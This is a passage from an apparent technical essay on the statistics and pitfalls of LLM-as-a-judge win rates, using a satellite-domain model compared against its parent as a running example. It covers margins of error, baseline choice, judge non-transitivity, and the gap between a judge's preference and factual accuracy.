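Close results are common because developers compare many models of similar strength. Stanford CRFM's students preferred Alpaca to text-davinci-003 by 90 comparisons to 89, so changing one verdict would have reversed the result. Alpaca's win rate was 50.3%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

Larger tests can be almost as fragile. In Stanford AIMS Lab's Arena-Hard-Auto results, Athene-V2-Chat is third at 0.716, a version of Llama 3.1 that NVIDIA adapted is fourth at 0.715, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fifth at 0.714. On 500 questions, the difference between third and fifth is one point. Claude would have moved from fifth to third if the judge had given it two heavy wins in place of two heavy losses.

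A ranking can show this uncertainty by letting models share a place. Chiang and colleagues describe a rule in which a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. In an example based on Arena votes in the documentation for LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first, with a score of 1,124 and an interval of 1,118 to 1,131. Applying the rule to the printed intervals puts the next five models joint second, although their scores run from 1,098 down to 1,075. The highest of these five would beat the lowest, 23 points below it, about 53% of the time. LMArena considers such ties part of the result and has always shown them in its rankings.

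More votes would separate some of these models. A vote gives the most information about the difference between two scores when its outcome is hard to predict. This information, called Fisher information, is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the win rate, so it is proportional to 0.25 for an even match and 0.146 at a win rate of 82.21%. Liu's *Fewer Battles, More Gain* uses this quantity to choose which models to compare next, and reports more reliable results than existing methods from the same number of comparisons. Chiang and colleagues had a similar rule for Arena, which favoured the pairs whose intervals would shrink most with one more vote. A test against a single baseline can't use either method, because there is only one pair to choose.

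### What the interval leaves out

All of these intervals measure only how much the win rate would vary with different questions from the same source if everything else stayed the same. For SSA-LLM-8B, everything else includes Qwen3-Max as judge, its instructions, the system prompts, the pipeline that wrote the questions and the single fine-tuned model that the team tested.

Changing the judge or the prompt can easily affect a win rate more than using a fresh set of questions. In LMSYS's tests, a change of judge doubled Yi-34B-Chat's win rate, and one extra sentence in the system prompt raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's by several points. An interval of two points either way, correctly calculated for one judge and one prompt, would not have accounted for either change.

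Training also adds variation, because fine-tuning usually processes the examples in random order, so a second run on the same data produces a slightly different model. If a developer wants to recommend a training method rather than one particular model, the margin should include this variation. Suppose that win rates have a standard deviation of two points between runs. The margin for SSA-LLM-8B would then be about 4.3 points instead of 1.85, and even an unlimited number of questions could not bring it below 3.9. The developer would need to train several models and compare their win rates, which costs far more than running the judge again.

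A judge's consistent mistakes are harder to deal with, because they don't show up as variation. Estimating their effect requires verdicts from someone more reliable, such as a domain expert, on at least some of the same pairs.

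## How the choice of baseline changes the result

SSA-LLM-8B had a win rate of 82.21% against Qwen3-8B. Its win rate against another model could be much higher or lower. A developer who ranks several models by their win rates against one baseline, or treats a high win rate as a sign of general quality, is assuming that the result would hold against other baselines.

### What transitivity would have to guarantee

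Transitivity means that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. A judge breaks it on a single question by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. But a cycle between models can arise even if the judge never contradicts itself. Suppose a test has equal numbers of three types of question, and the judge always ranks three models like this:

| Question type | Best | Middle | Worst |
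|---|---|---|---|
| Derivations | A | B | C |
| Calculations | B | C | A |
| System design | C | A | B |

A beats B on two of the three types, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. If A is the baseline, C has a win rate of 67% and B only 33%, so C looks best. If B is the baseline, A looks best, and if C is the baseline, B looks best.

Ranking models by their win rates against one baseline can contradict their head-to-head results, even when there are no cycles. Suppose A wins 30% of the time against a strong baseline and B wins 35%, but A beats B 55% of the time. These results contain no cycle, yet B ranks above A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this cannot happen because odds multiply. If the odds are 2 to 1 for A against B and 3 to 1 for B against C, they must be 6 to 1 for A against C. When this product rule holds, every baseline puts the models in the same order.

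### How often model judges contradict themselves

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that a judge's preferences are transitive, using 20 models' answers to AlpacaEval's questions. They showed every pair of answers in both orders to two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. For several sets of three models, they counted the questions on which the judge's preferences were non-transitive.

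GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, but C over A) on 4.0% of questions when the three models were far apart in strength and 8.5% when they were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share was between 21% and 23% in every case. This was only slightly more consistent than a judge choosing at random, which would produce a cycle 25% of the time because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's preference in at least one pair on more than 96% of the questions.

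Position bias wasn't the only cause of non-transitive preferences, since GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on questions where the order of the answers made no difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but made non-transitive preferences more common. Allowing ties made both problems worse.

Most of these contradictions cancelled out over a whole test. After balancing the orders, Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the models' overall win rates. The rankings still depended on the baseline. When each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings, and any two rankings agreed on 61% of places on average. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each had a 50% win rate against the other, but with Claude 3 Opus as the baseline, GPT-4-Turbo's win rate was 72% and GPT-4o's was 68%.

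The 20% figure probably exaggerates the problem. When two neighbouring models swap places, both count as having moved. With AlpacaEval's 805 questions, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so chance alone would cause some swaps.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other in a round-robin and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. With an adjustment for answer length, this raised the Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking, which would be 100% if the two orders were identical, from 95.0% to 96.4%. Without the adjustment, the correlation rose from 81.4% to 85.4%. Adjusting for length raised the fixed baseline's correlation by 13.6 points, far more than adding opponents did.

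Newer judges are not always more consistent. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers, the share of non-transitive cases was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reported much lower rates for four judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, that compared summaries of science articles. At most 1.7% of the usable triples contained a cycle, but a triple was usable only if the judge had picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. In the worst settings, only 117 to 161 of the 800 triples qualified. The judges rarely contradicted themselves when they had stable preferences, but they often had no stable preference between closely matched summaries.

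Ties can break transitivity too. A judge may call A equal to B, and B equal to C, but prefer A to C. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested groups of four or five answers with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, and found violations in 15.22% of the groups, mostly from ties. When they settled ties using the probabilities the judge had assigned to each verdict, the rate fell to 4.40%.

Cycles are most likely when the answers are similar. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) connects this to an old result from voting theory that cycles are very common when the options are nearly equal. In *Back to Blackwell* (2026), the judge compared several answers to each prompt, all from the same small model. Even with a checklist of criteria, its preferences often formed cycles once there were enough answers. Developers who test many slightly different versions of one domain model face a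 similar problem.

### Baselines that are too strong or too weak

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied which models make good baselines. They took 22 models' answers to the 750 questions in a newer version of Arena-Hard and had five judges compare every pair of answers to each question, for a total of more than 850,000 comparisons. For each judge, they then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the ranking from each single baseline matched the ranking from all the pairs. Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated.

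With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-strength model, with a tau of 0.957. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the study, with a tau of 0.818. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest, was almost as bad, with a tau of 0.827. The choice of baseline affected the rankings about as much as the choice of judge.

The reason is that o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 questions, so those questions couldn't help rank its opponents. A question is informative about two models only if they get different verdicts against the baseline. On average, 45% of questions were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3-mini, the highest share in the study. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 55-to-45 advantage between two models takes 617 informative questions. With o3 as the baseline, a test would need 1,372 questions to provide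 that many, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has.

Saturation also hides large differences between models that nearly always beat a weak baseline. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rise in win rate from 98% to 99% corresponds to 122 Elo points, while a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to only seven. On 500 questions, the margin of error at 98% is about 1.2 percentage points, so the test couldn't reliably distinguish a 98% model from a 99% one.

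A domain model can easily beat a weak baseline and still be worse than other models that a user could choose. Doll and colleagues' German medical model, for example, clearly beat its parent model but lost most of its comparisons with a larger general model.

### Several baselines and direct tournaments

The baseline affects rankings based on human votes as well. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) used 55,000 Arena votes to rank models by their win rates against one fixed opponent at a time. The Kendall correlation with Arena's official ranking ranged from 0.40 when the opponent was GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's baseline, to 0.58 when it was Claude Instant 1. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since each ranking used only the votes involving its baseline.

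Using several baselines can improve a ranking, although part of the improvement may come from having more data. WildBench, another benchmark with a model judge, compares each model with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B. *The Progress Illusion* reports that the combined score had a correlation of 0.900 with Arena's ranking, against 0.852 to 0.890 for the three baselines separately. The gain was larger for models within two points of each other, where the combined score had a correlation of 0.455 and no single baseline had one above zero. But three baselines require three times as many comparisons. The paper also reports that spreading AlpacaEval's usual number of comparisons over several baselines did not consistently improve the rankings.

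A tournament can rank models without a baseline. *Arena-Lite* (Son, Oh and colleagues) runs a separate knockout for every question. It pairs the models at random, the judge picks the better answer from each pair, and the winners meet until one is left. A Bradley-Terry fit then combines the matches from all the questions into a ranking. A knockout between n models takes n − 1 matches per question, one fewer than comparing all n with an outside baseline.

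With a good judge, the tournament was only slightly better than the fixed baseline. On 500 questions and 19 models, with GPT-4o as the judge, the Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking was 0.970 for the tournament and 0.964 for the fixed baseline. With GPT-4o-mini it was 0.933 against 0.912, and with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.850 against 0.820. The fixed baseline was slightly ahead with GPT-4o and 250 questions, at 0.963 to 0.960, although Son and colleagues describe the tournament as consistently more reliable. The fixed baseline also did better with the two smallest judges, which they consider too unreliable to use with either method.

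A knockout tournament adds nothing when there are only two models to compare. In the test of SSA-LLM-8B, it would be one match per question between the domain model and its parent, which is the comparison Linghu and colleagues ran.

### When the opponent is a close relative

A domain model and its parent are close relatives, and human votes between related models don't follow the product rule. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. They added a multiplier, k, to the Bradley-Terry model:

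log-odds that A beats B = k × (A's score − B's score).

For unrelated models, k is 1. A higher k means that votes between the two models are more one-sided than their scores predict. The estimated k was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. With a k of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% predicted from the two models' results against other opponents.

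The usual explanation is that similar options share most of the features on which tastes differ. Suppose an old and a new version of a model both answer the satellite question with a full derivation, but the old version uses the wrong value for the Earth's gravity. A voter who dislikes long answers dislikes both equally, so they choose based on the error. If the new version were instead compared with an unrelated model that gave a short, wrong answer, some voters would choose that answer because it is short, which would move the win rate towards 50%.

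In statistical terms, each answer's appeal to a voter is its model's score plus some random variation. If the variation has correlation ρ between two related models and none between unrelated ones, then

k = 1 ÷ √(1 − ρ).

A multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. The data fit this account, because votes were more decisive between models with similar wording or formatting. Bakshi and colleagues caution that this is an association they can't explain from the votes. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed the same pattern, with a multiplier of 1.24 for versions, but was too small to establish that figure on its own.

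Voters called a tie in 44% of the comparisons between versions of the same model and in 35% of those between unrelated models. The multiplier of 1.37 leaves ties out, and counting them as half wins reduces it to 1.19.

If the same effect applied to SSA-LLM-8B, its win rate over Qwen3-8B would correctly measure how often the judge preferred it to its parent, but would exaggerate its advantage over other models. With a multiplier of 1.37, an unrelated model that did as well as SSA-LLM-8B against other models would beat Qwen3-8B about 75% of the time, rather than 82%. With a multiplier of 1.19, the figure would be 78%.

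Bakshi and colleagues did not test a domain model against its parent, and their multiplier may not hold for that comparison. Their votes came from the public and mostly concerned general questions. Fine-tuning on new reference answers can also greatly change a model's wording and layout, which would make the two models' answers less alike than those of two ordinary versions.

In Doll and colleagues' results, by contrast, comparison with the parent model made the improvement look smaller than comparison with a larger general model did. The parent won 0.09 of its comparisons with the larger model. The adapted model beat the parent at odds of 2 to 1, so the product rule predicts a win rate of about 0.17 against the larger model. The actual rate was 0.31. This is a single case, and a win rate as low as 0.09 is a shaky basis for such a calculation, but it shows that the error can go in either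 direction.

Using a model as the baseline may also favour larger models from the same family, though the evidence is weak. In *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024), 20 models judged one another's advice on personal conflicts, with Qwen-1.5-32B as the baseline. Qwen-1.5-110B came first, ahead of GPT-4o, although it was only 20th on Arena. Zhao and colleagues suggest there may be a "successor bias". But Qwen-1.5-72B, another larger model from the same family, came seventh and scored slightly below the baseline.

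### A baseline that could have done better

The parent can also be a weaker baseline than it needs to be. The quality of Qwen3-8B's answers depends on its instructions, the documents it has access to and whether it reasons first. Improving any of these for the baseline could lower the domain model's win rate even if the domain model stays the same.

In the SSA-LLM-8B test, the domain model's odds of winning fell from 4.6:1 to 2.8:1 when both models reasoned before answering, and the baseline's share of wins rose by almost half. Linghu and colleagues attribute this to the baseline's better use of its general knowledge.

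That is plausible, but the test changed both models at once, so some of the narrowing may have come from the domain model. On IFEval, the instruction-following test, reasoning raised the baseline's score by about one point and lowered the domain model's by almost four. Comparing each model's reasoned answers with its own direct ones would show how much each gained or lost. It would also be useful to compare the domain model's direct answers with Qwen3-8B's reasoned answers, which a user can get without any training.

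Reasoning doesn't help with every task. *AstroMind* (2026) tested small models on interpreting the behaviour of spacecraft, with and without an added reasoning procedure. Most scores improved with the procedure, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy in assessing threats fell from 45.45% to 44.71%.

Giving the baseline access to documents is another alternative to training. Linghu and colleagues argue that retrieval can't replace training a model in an engineering field's workflows, constraints and ways of reasoning, but they report no comparison with a baseline that had retrieval. Their pipeline generated the test questions from technical documents, so a baseline that could search those documents might find many of the answers.

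*A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (2026) tested a model by giving it the passage containing the answer along with four irrelevant passages from the same field. The model could still make good use of the right passage, but when a question required an inference beyond the text, it tended to reply that the answer wasn't there. Retrieval might therefore narrow the gap more on factual questions than on questions about designing or evaluating a system.

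Improving the baseline's instructions is easier still, and LMSYS's experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo showed that adding a single sentence can have a large effect. SSA-LLM-8B was trained on thousands of answers selected for qualities similar to the judge's three criteria. A fairer test would at least name those criteria in the baseline's prompt. Otherwise, some of the 82.21% win rate may reflect a difference in how the two models interpreted the task.

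### Human professionals as the baseline

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, uses human work as the baseline. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied realistic tasks and their own finished work, such as a legal brief or an engineering design. Other experts in the same occupation then compared that work with a model's without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025. Both figures count a tie as a full success, so they are higher than they would be if ties counted as half.

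When the baseline is a professional's work, parity indicates that the model's work is about as good as a qualified person's. A reader can judge quality from an 82% win rate over Qwen3-8B only if they already know how good Qwen3-8B is. But professional work is expensive to collect, and it varies with the person who did it. Like any other baseline, it also stops distinguishing between models once they beat it nearly every time.

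### The case for a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline requires far fewer pairings than a round-robin. Ranking 20 models against one of them takes 19 pairings, while a round-robin takes 190. Adding a twenty-first model takes one more pairing with a fixed baseline and 20 more with a round-robin. Xu and colleagues reduce that number with a tournament that places each new model by matching it against opponents of similar strength, which would take about five pairings for the twenty-first model. But a fixed baseline is simpler, and it measures every model against the same standard.

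Whether training helped is a question about only two models, the trained model and the parent it was trained from, so the answer doesn't depend on transitivity. Don-Yehiya and colleagues criticise fixed baselines on leaderboards, but they see no need for an additional reference model when there is a natural baseline or when there are no more than three models to compare. Direct comparison also avoids the error that Bakshi and colleagues found in scores for related models. In their simulations, about 260 direct votes estimated the win rate between two related models with a typical error of three points, while estimates from votes against other opponents stayed 2.5 points off no matter how many votes there were.

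Other questions need other opponents:

| Question | Suitable baseline |
|---|---|
| Did the training help? | The parent, with the same settings |
| Was training better than a cheaper method? | The parent with good instructions, retrieval or reasoning |
| Should a user switch to this model? | The best model the user could otherwise afford |
| Is its work as good as a specialist's? | A specialist's answers to the same questions |

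Win rates against the parent model are also a poor way to tell which of several training methods is best. If one version of a domain model beats the parent 78% of the time and another 81%, the second may still lose to the first in a direct comparison, particularly if they do well on different types of question. That comparison adds only one more pair of models to evaluate.

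## Being preferred and being right: what "better in the domain" means

A domain model can beat its parent model in a fair comparison without being more accurate, because a judge's preference depends on more than correctness. Domain quality is how well a model's answers serve a competent person doing the field's real work. It has six parts. Suppose a satellite operator asks whether to move a satellite out of the path of debris.

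| Part | What it requires | A failure in the debris case |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The statements and figures are true | The collision probability is ten times too low |
| Completeness | Nothing the user needs is missing | The answer leaves out the time of closest approach |
| Severity of errors | Any mistakes do little harm | A wrong sign sends the satellite towards the debris |
| Stated uncertainty | The confidence matches the evidence | The answer predicts a miss of 200 m without mentioning a tracking error of 500 m |
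| Usability | The user can act on the answer | The answer explains manoeuvres in general but gives no direction or burn time |
| Coverage | The model does well across the field's real tasks | The model can answer this question but can't schedule a radar |

Coverage describes the model rather than a single answer, so only a varied set of questions can test it. The parts of quality can also conflict. A more complete answer contains more statements that could be wrong, and an answer that expresses uncertainty may look less useful than one that simply recommends a manoeuvre.

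### What a single verdict leaves out

A judge has to reduce all of this to A, B or a tie. Qwen3-Max's three criteria (professionalism, completeness and usability) don't mention correctness or stated uncertainty, although a judge may well consider an error unprofessional. Naming every part in the instructions would not settle how much each one counts. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that model judges can weight the criteria they receive very unequally.

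A win rate is especially poor at showing how serious a model's errors are. Suppose a domain model answers 95 out of 100 questions slightly more clearly than its baseline, but for the other five it recommends a manoeuvre that would cause a collision. No operator would accept this model, yet its win rate is 95%. Counting strong verdicts three times, as Arena-Hard-Auto does, lowers the win rate only to 86%.

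Some researchers see pairwise comparison's tolerance of rare errors as an advantage. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports that overall scores, such as accuracy, tend to underrate strong models that make rare but significant errors, and that pairwise comparison identifies these models well. That is useful when the errors are easy to catch, but in collision avoidance they may matter more than the rest of the model's performance.

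A win rate also measures only relative quality. If both answers to the debris question are dangerous, the judge can still prefer the better-written one, and the program records a win. In *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?*, the fine-tuned models' lead over their parents narrowed as the parents became stronger, because the parents' answers were already competitive. A large domain model can therefore have a lower win rate over its parent than a small one has over its own, and still give better answers than the small one.

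### How the less accurate model can win

A simple model shows how preference and accuracy can come apart. Treat every answer as either right or wrong, and let

- T be the share of questions on which only the domain model is right,
- B be the share on which only the baseline is right, and
- N be the remaining share, on which both are right or both are wrong.

When only one answer is right, the judge picks it with probability a. When both are right or both are wrong, correctness can't decide the matter, and the judge picks the domain model's answer for its style with probability s. Then

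win rate = T × a + B × (1 − a) + N × s.

Suppose the domain model alone is right on 15% of questions and the baseline alone on 25%, so the domain model is ten points less accurate. If a = 0.65 and s = 0.9, the win rate is

0.15 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 72.5%.

Rearranging the formula separates the effect of accuracy from that of style:

win rate − 50% = (T − B) × (a − ½) + N × (s − ½).

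In this example, the domain model's lower accuracy lowers its win rate by 1.5 points, while its style raises it by 24. The table shows the win rate for other values of a and s.

| | s = 0.5 | s = 0.55 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.65 | 48.5% | 51.5% | 60.5% | 72.5% |
| a = 0.8 | 47.0% | 50.0% | 59.0% | 71.0% |
| a = 1 | 45.0% | 48.0% | 57.0% | 69.0% |

A judge that always recognises the right answer (a = 1) would still give the less accurate model a win rate of 69% if s = 0.9. Reducing the effect of style helps much more than raising a. The more accurate model wins more often only if s is below 0.525 when a = 0.65, or below 0.583 when a = 1. In general, the win rate follows accuracy when style has little effect, when the models seldom do equally well, or when the more accurate model has the style the judge prefers.

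The formula doesn't depend on how many of the N questions both models got right, so the win rate is 72.5% whether they both got all of them right or both got all of them wrong. In the first case, the domain model's accuracy is 75% and the baseline's is 85%. In the second, the figures are 15% and 25%.

The model is too simple in two respects. First, a high s may reflect a real improvement rather than style, because two correct answers can differ in completeness or usability, and two wrong ones in how much harm they would do. Second, style can also influence the judge when only one answer is right. Suppose the judge picks the right answer with probability 0.95 when it is the domain model's, but only 0.35 when it is the baseline's. The average is still 0.65, but the domain model's win rate rises to 84.5% even though it is less accurate, which is higher than SSA-LLM-8B's 82.21%. Nobody has measured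 these quantities for SSA-LLM-8B. It may well be more accurate than its parent, but its win rate can't establish that.

### Fine-tuned models that won, and one that lost

In an early example, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small models on ChatGPT's conversations and had about 70 crowd workers compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the best models' answers as equal or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and exam questions, the fine-tuned models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Fine-tuning had taught them to write confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong.

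The same team also found that narrow training can work. They used ChatGPT to generate roughly 6,000 question-and-answer pairs similar to those in Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. A model fine-tuned on these pairs became much more accurate on that test, nearly matching ChatGPT. This result is encouraging for domain models, which also train on a limited range of questions.

Feuer and colleagues later showed more directly that a model's win rate can rise without its knowledge improving. They compared a model called Magpie before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model to give the kind of answers judges prefer. Its win rate on Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 18.0% to 40.8%, while its score on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. Its safety score rose by five points, so the judge may have been rewarding a real improvement, but not one in knowledge.

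Judges don't always prefer the fine-tuned model. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025), a Claude model graded answers to 50 prompts from a fine-tuned model and its parent. The parent scored higher on 23 prompts and the fine-tuned model on nine, with 18 ties, giving the fine-tuned model a win rate of 36% if ties count as half a win. Domain accuracy averaged 2.14 out of three for the parent and 1.74 for the fine-tuned model. The judge's explanations were consistent with a separate fact check, which found that the fine-tuned model made confident errors. The judge graded each answer separately and was explicitly told to mark accuracy, which probably helped it assess accuracy correctly.

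### When preferences do track accuracy

The best evidence that preferences can track accuracy comes from Remeli and Hardt (2026) in *Correct Looks Better*, an ICML paper. They took five benchmarks with known answers and removed any multiple-choice options, so that models had to write out their answers. For each benchmark, they ranked between 10 and 27 models by accuracy, then ranked the same models by Bradley-Terry scores computed from the preferences of a judge that didn't have the answer key.

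The two rankings were very similar. On MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult questions in many subjects, the comparison covered 12 models and 492 questions. With gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, as the judge, the rankings differed on the order of only about four of the 66 pairs of models. On three other benchmarks, covering graduate-level science, school mathematics and reasoning puzzles, they differed on 7% to 9% of pairs.

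The fifth benchmark, SimpleQA, tests knowledge of obscure facts, and the judge could answer only 4.9% of its questions correctly. Even so, the judge's preferences put only about 20% of the pairs in a different order, compared with 38% when it marked each answer as right or wrong. Two other weak judges did much worse on SimpleQA. The Kendall correlation between their preference rankings and accuracy was only 0.16 for phi-4 and 0.24 for Gemma 3 27B.

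These results seem surprising because both answers were right or both were wrong in almost 58% of the comparisons, close to the 60% in the worked example. Yet those comparisons alone produced a ranking with a Kendall correlation of 0.68 with accuracy, against 0.80 for all comparisons. Remeli and Hardt trace part of this to a fault they call echo, in which a model finishes its answer and then repeats it or invents new questions. When they added echo to one of two answers, the judge's preference for that answer fell from 65% to 29%. Echo had no clear effect when only one of the answers was right.

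Less accurate models tended to echo more, so the judge's bias against echo helped put the models in the right order. In the worked example's terms, s favoured the more accurate model. Fine-tuning can break that link by giving a model a polished style without making it more accurate. Remeli and Hardt did not test models optimised to win comparisons, and they leave open whether their result holds for open-ended questions.

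Remeli and Hardt also gave their judge a different task from Qwen3-Max's, asking which answer it was more confident was correct rather than which was more professional, complete and usable. On SimpleQA, they left out comparisons in which a model had declined to answer, as Claude models did on 36% to 62% of questions, so those results can't show whether a judge gives a model credit for admitting that it doesn't know. They also point out that a ranking can't show when even the best model is bad at the task, which they call "collective incompetence".

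Feuer and colleagues found a weaker relationship. For eight leading models, scores on Arena-Hard-Auto correlated at only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. But they compared preferences on one set of questions with accuracy on others, whereas Remeli and Hardt used the same questions for both. With only eight models of similar strength, one or two can also easily change the correlation.

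Ranking many models roughly correctly is easier than deciding between two similar ones. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) shows that a judge's inconsistencies occur mostly between closely ranked competitors, where they do little harm to the overall ranking. This is a good defence of using model judges for leaderboards, but it offers less support for using them to compare a domain model with its parent, because the two may differ only slightly in accuracy.

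### Whether the questions resemble the work

SSA-Test, the set of 1,644 questions used to measure the 82.21% win rate, came from the same pipeline as SSA-LLM-8B's training data. QWQ-Plus writes each question from a passage and related passages the pipeline retrieves, and Qwen-Max filters the answers for technical soundness, completeness, coherence and whether they make sense on their own.

Linghu and colleagues tried 25 settings for retrieving passages in their pipeline and adopted the one whose resulting questions and answers Qwen3-Max scored highest. Qwen3-Max was also the judge in the final comparison.

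The test used different documents from the training data, so SSA-LLM-8B is unlikely to have simply memorised the answers. But it had still been trained on the pipeline's nine question templates, and Qwen3-8B had not. From that training, SSA-LLM-8B had learned how long an answer to a "solution decision-making" question should be, what it should cover and in what order.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 56 general models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computing. When the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same practice data, both gaps shrank to about half a point. The newer models seem to have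 gained their advantage mostly from more practice at this kind of task, even without having seen the test questions.

Their remedy is to give every model the same practice before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) also uses this approach to compare models' potential. It can't be applied directly here, because training Qwen3-8B on the same data would turn it into SSA-LLM-8B. But Linghu and colleagues could run the pipeline on documents about another engineering field, such as power grids, and train a second copy of Qwen3-8B on the results and the same 600,000 general samples. That copy would learn the form of the answers without learning about satellites. If SSA-LLM-8B beat the copy only 60% of the time, most of SSA-LLM-8B's lead over the original Qwen3-8B would come from something other than knowledge of satellites.

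The form of an answer may be part of its quality in the domain, since engineers may want every derivation to state its assumptions. But the form in SSA-Test reflects the team's templates and Qwen models, and the team has not yet asked engineers whether they want that form.

Questions written by a model can also be easier for models than questions written by people. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) found this in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, where models wrote new versions of two reading tests, though the new questions were often valid. Easier questions increase the share that both of the models being compared get right, which gives style more influence over the win rate.

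A test can also favour the model that wrote it. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) reports this bias in translation tests and finds that it is stronger when the same model also scores the answers. QWQ-Plus didn't compete in the SSA-LLM-8B test, but SSA-LLM-8B was trained on its answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) finds that judges can favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge.

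Some evidence also supports tests like SSA-Test. *SHELF* (2026), a study of library cataloguing tasks, cites work by Majurski and Matuszek showing that model-written tests based on real documents can reproduce the rankings from tests compiled by people. As a precaution, *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) instructs the question writer to produce only questions that a domain expert could answer without seeing the source passage. But a model trained on the question writer's own answers is a harder case for these tests than a ranking of general models.

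Another approach is to collect existing questions instead of generating them. Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*, gathered prompts from public datasets and sorted them by field and language with a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples. They sampled evenly from each category and removed poor prompts by hand, which left 1,573 prompts in 14 categories, including law, medicine and finance. They report a separate win rate for each category. Because small categories gave unstable results, they added prompts to any category with fewer than about 90 to 100.

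Across ten models, their ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.915 with Arena's. This is evidence that the questions can predict public preferences, but Arena's ranking is also based on preferences, so the correlation can't show that the preferred answers were correct. In coding, they noticed that GPT-4o favoured well-explained answers even when the code was worse, and changed its instructions to put correctness ahead of style.

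SSA-Test covers more than factual recall, and its subjects range from debris tracking to threat assessment. But Linghu and colleagues acknowledge that they used only public documents, which leave out restricted material on mission-critical decisions. A fuller test of coverage would include questions that satellite operators have had to answer.

### What the other scores add

Linghu and colleagues also report several scores that don't depend on a judge. The table shows the win rate and the most relevant of these scores, all measured without visible reasoning.

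| Measure | Qwen3-8B | SSA-LLM-8B | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on SSA-Test | – | 82.21% | Which answers Qwen3-Max prefers | Whether the answers are correct |
| BLEU-1 on SSA-Test | 21.33% | 52.08% | Whether the wording is closer to the reference answers | Whether the model has gained knowledge or only phrasing |
| ROUGE-1 on SSA-Test | 42.31% | 53.03% | The same, with more weight on how much of the reference the answer covers | The same |
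| GPQA Diamond | 51.52% | 44.44% | Accuracy on graduate-level science questions | Skill at space situational awareness |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.24% | 67.13% | Accuracy on exam questions in many subjects | Whether the space data caused the change |

BLEU-1 rose by almost 31 points and ROUGE-1 by less than 11, and answer length probably explains part of the difference. This version of ROUGE-1 combines the share of the answer's words found in the reference with the share of the reference's words found in the answer. Qwen3-8B scored 42.31%, which is possible only if at least 27% of the words in its answers, on average, occurred in the references. Its BLEU-1 score was below 27%, most likely because BLEU penalises answers shorter than the reference. If both metrics split the text into words in the same way, Qwen3-8B's answers were often shorter than the references, and some of the rise in BLEU-1 came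 from SSA-LLM-8B writing longer ones.

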